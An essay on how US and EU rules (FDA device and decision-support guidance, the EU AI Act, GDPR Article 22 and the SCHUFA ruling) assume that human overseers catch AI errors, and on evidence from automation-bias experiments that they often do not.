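If someone writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a proof checker can verify every step, so the reader doesn't have to trust an AI's choice of which steps to show her. She still has to check that the formal statement means what she thinks it means, which is much easier than checking the proof. But many of the questions people ask AI systems have no formal statement to check.

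## Laws that depend on AI being advisory

The law may treat someone as having made a decision even if she couldn't judge what an AI showed her. In the United States and the European Union, the rules for an AI system often depend on whether it informs a decision or makes one. Lawmakers who make this distinction assume that a person who is free to reject advice will use her own judgment. The experiments on marks and verdicts let us check that assumption for each rule.

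### Software that marks, diagnoses or sorts

The FDA regulates image-reading software according to what it shows the clinician. The online US federal regulations (eCFR) describe four types of this software in radiology.

| Type | What the software does | What its maker must demonstrate |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (CAD) | Marks suspicious spots, without recommending a diagnosis | Readers perform better with it |
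| Diagnosis | Characterises lesions as suspicious for cancer | Readers perform better with it |
| Detection and diagnosis | Marks findings and characterises them | Readers detect or diagnose better with it |
| Triage | Alerts clinicians to urgent scans, without marking a location | Triage works, for example because clinicians see urgent scans sooner |

Triage software does almost the reverse of pointing. The rule allows it to flag a scan as urgent, but not to show the radiologist where to look. It may not remove scans from her queue, and every scan still gets the usual reading by default. That protects patients only if radiologists read the unflagged scans as carefully as they would without the software. But the lack of an alert, like the lack of marks on a mammogram, suggests that nothing is wrong, and the rule does not require makers to test whether radiologists miss more on those scans.

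All four types are in the middle of three risk classes, so makers need FDA clearance but not the full approval that the ImageChecker needed in 1998. FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) moved detection software down from the strictest class. One commenter had asked the agency to require data on performance in clinical use, periodic retraining for clinicians and quality checks. The FDA declined because it had received no reports of problems with these devices in ten years and had seen no sign that studies after the devices' release were necessary.

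Problem reports are a poor way to learn whether marks lead radiologists to miss cancers. If a radiologist overlooks an unmarked tumour, the software has not broken down, and she can't know whether she would have found the tumour without it. Comparisons of clinics can reveal such effects. Lehman and colleagues had already reported in 2015 that American radiologists found no more cancers with the software than without it.

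The FDA relied instead on labelling, which must describe the intended reading procedure and user training. But a label can't stop a busy radiologist from looking at the software's marks before she has finished her own search.

### One answer or a list

Some software that advises clinicians is not legally a medical device, so the FDA doesn't review it before it goes on sale. Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The software must meet four conditions:

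1. it does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings;
2. it works from medical information, such as patient records and treatment guidelines;
3. it supports a health professional's decision or gives her recommendations;
4. it is intended to let her review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The first condition concerns the software's input rather than its output. It excludes anything that marks a mammogram, so a program that only puts a mark on an image is a device. A program that reads a patient's record and ranks chemotherapy drugs for her doctor may not be a device, even though a ranking is much closer to a conclusion than a mark is.

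The third condition depends partly on the form of the output. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) accepted lists of options, even ranked ones, but not a single specific recommendation. It explained that users are "more likely to accept a single output as correct" without considering other information, citing a 2004 conference paper on automation bias in time-critical systems.

The FDA revised its position in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January and replaced with a slightly corrected version on 29 January. The table assumes that the software meets the other conditions, except in the last row.

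| Output | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| List of options, ranked or unranked | Not a device | Not a device |
| Single recommendation | Device | Device, but the FDA won't enforce the rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" |
| Risk score for a disease | Device | The FDA won't enforce the rules for some, such as a score for future heart disease |
| Advice for an urgent decision | Device | Device |

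A single recommendation still fails the third condition, but in many cases that no longer matters in practice. The agency also deleted its explanation of why one answer is riskier than a list. It still defines automation bias, but now only under the fourth condition, where it discusses time pressure and whether clinicians can review the basis for advice.

The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA hasn't defined "clinically appropriate". Another firm, DLA Piper (2026), notes that the agency can withdraw its leniency for a product or a whole category. The FDA revised the guidance without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for a change of this size.

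The FDA's 2022 distinction between lists and single answers had little experimental support. Shi and colleagues found that raters who saw three candidate answers in random order corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes than raters without help. A ranked list, which the FDA accepts, also shows the doctor which answer the software ranks highest. But weak evidence for lists doesn't show that single answers are safe, and the new guidance cites no evidence that they are. The agency could have responded to the same doubts by regulating both.

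The new exception also depends on a judgment that the software may make. In one of the FDA's examples, a program usually lists several possible diagnoses but shows only one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". Suppose it shows a single diagnosis for 600 patients and is right 97 percent of the time. For the other 18, the correct diagnosis never appears on the screen. Their doctors would benefit most from a list, but they don't get one because the program wrongly ruled out the alternatives. The missing list may also reassure these doctors, much as missing marks reassure radiologists.

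The fourth condition assumes that clinicians who can review the basis for a recommendation will do so. The FDA recommends that makers explain the software's data, methods and test results in plain language, and provide relevant facts about the patient. In one of its examples, a program that ranks treatments for depression fails the condition because doctors can't see the full reports of the studies behind the ranking. Making those reports available would bring the program closer to meeting it, even if doctors, like the participants in the question-answering experiment described earlier, rarely opened them.

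The FDA's treatment of urgent decisions is easier to defend, because a clinician who must act quickly can't independently review the advice, however well the maker explains it. The new leniency can apply to a program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease, but not to one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

### The power to override

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems, which include many used to assess job applicants or creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, remain aware of "automation bias" (the article's term), and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output and to stop the system.

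The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that made the change, cites delays in technical standards and national enforcement bodies. It also weakens a separate training duty, so that companies must take measures to support learning among staff who use AI but no longer have to ensure that they know enough about it.

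Oversight requires the power to override, but the experiments show that this power guarantees little. The Nottingham readers were free to ignore the software and still found fewer of the cancers it missed. A radiologist can reject a false mark, but when the software leaves a tumour unmarked, she sees no decision on the screen to override.

Awareness of automation bias is also a modest remedy, because even the strong warnings in the Warwick experiments did not significantly help people find tumours on images without a box.

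Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some law-enforcement and border uses. If each person wrongly confirmed 30 percent of false matches and their errors were unrelated, 9 percent would get past both. But both people see the match that the AI proposed, so the same resemblance could mislead them both, and as many as 30 percent could get past.

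Some systems avoid Article 14 because their role is limited. Under Article 6 of the Act, a system in a normally high-risk field can fall outside the high-risk category if it only does a preparatory task and poses no significant risk, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the decision. Systems that profile people can't use this exception. A system that shows an official which documents to read might qualify. The maker assesses whether it does before release, when there may be little evidence of how officials will respond to its selections.

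### A credit score as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

A company might try to avoid this rule by having software advise and a person sign off. A case against the German credit agency SCHUFA tested a similar arrangement between two companies. A woman who was refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it calculated her credit score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

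In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract (quoted in National Law Review, *CJEU Decides on Use of Automatically Generated Scoring Values*, 2023). The score doesn't have to trigger a refusal automatically. The article explains that it is enough if the score in fact makes the person ineligible.

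The Court looked at the score's effect because its form revealed little about who was deciding. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low. If the score had counted only as preparation, the applicant would have had trouble getting an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Because of the judgment, the duties under Article 22 can fall on the agency as well as the lender, as Ruth Boardman writes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*.

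Whether a score counts as a decision or only as information therefore depends on how the lender uses it, which fits the systems view. By the same reasoning, a bare mark on a mammogram could amount to a decision if a clinic recalled nearly every woman whose mammogram had one.

But a lender can rely heavily on scores and still use good judgment. Suppose two lenders each receive 100 scores, ten of them wrong, and each departs from the score five times. The first lender departs only from wrong scores, so it corrects half of the mistakes. The second departs only from correct scores, so it corrects none and adds five mistakes of its own. Both followed 95 of the 100 scores, so a court that looked only at how often they followed the scores could not tell them apart.

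### What a human overseer is for

Ben Green argues that rules of this kind can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they depend on people doing things that the evidence suggests they can't do reliably, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. The policies also give agencies a reason to adopt flawed systems, since a person is supposedly there to catch the errors. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software's maker can blame that person.

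In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a disputed commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, provided that they exercised their own discretion and the score did not determine the sentence. The court required written warnings about the score's limitations but did not require a test of whether judges could tell when a score was wrong.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before adopting one. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

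There is still a good case for requiring a human decision-maker, even one who catches few errors, because someone then has to answer for the outcome and can be asked to give reasons. The GDPR gives people the right to contest many automated decisions and have a person intervene, and the AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs that can help reconstruct what happened. An appeal also differs from routine checking because the person appealing believes there has been a mistake and may have evidence the software lacked, which gives the reviewer a reason to look again and a place to start.

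Appeals work best for people who know that a decision went against them. A rejected loan applicant can complain, but a woman whose tumour nobody noticed receives an all-clear and has no reason to. Logs may help explain her case after someone has discovered the cancer.

Whether a weak overseer is better than none depends on whether the agency would use the algorithm without a rule requiring oversight. If it would, a person who corrects one mistake in five is an improvement, as long as she doesn't introduce more mistakes than she corrects. But if the promise of human oversight persuades the agency to use the algorithm, the rule contributes to the four in five mistakes she misses.

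### Testing people on the AI's mistakes

None of these rules explicitly requires anyone to measure how people perform when the AI is wrong. The FDA comes closest by requiring makers of marking and diagnostic software to show that readers do better with it. But readers' average performance can improve even if they stop catching the cancers that the software misses. The FDA also requires enough test cases from important groups, such as patients with other diseases or images from different equipment, but it doesn't list cases the software gets wrong as one of those groups.

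A maker that already has readers examine the same cases with and without its software could add the correction rate with little extra analysis. But if a test includes 100 cancers and the software marks 90, only ten are left for measuring how readers handle its misses. Adding readers would not make those ten tumours more representative, so the maker would have to collect more cases that the software gets wrong, as the Nottingham researchers did. For advisory software outside the device rules, the FDA says only that makers may "in some cases" need usability testing to check that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation.

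Europe could go further because the standards for high-risk systems are still unfinished. Once the EU publishes them in its official journal, a maker that follows them will be presumed to comply with the parts of the Act they cover. Standards for Article 14 could require makers to test overseers on cases where the system is known to be wrong. If they require only a warning about automation bias and a way to override the output, a maker could meet them without finding out how many of its system's mistakes people catch.
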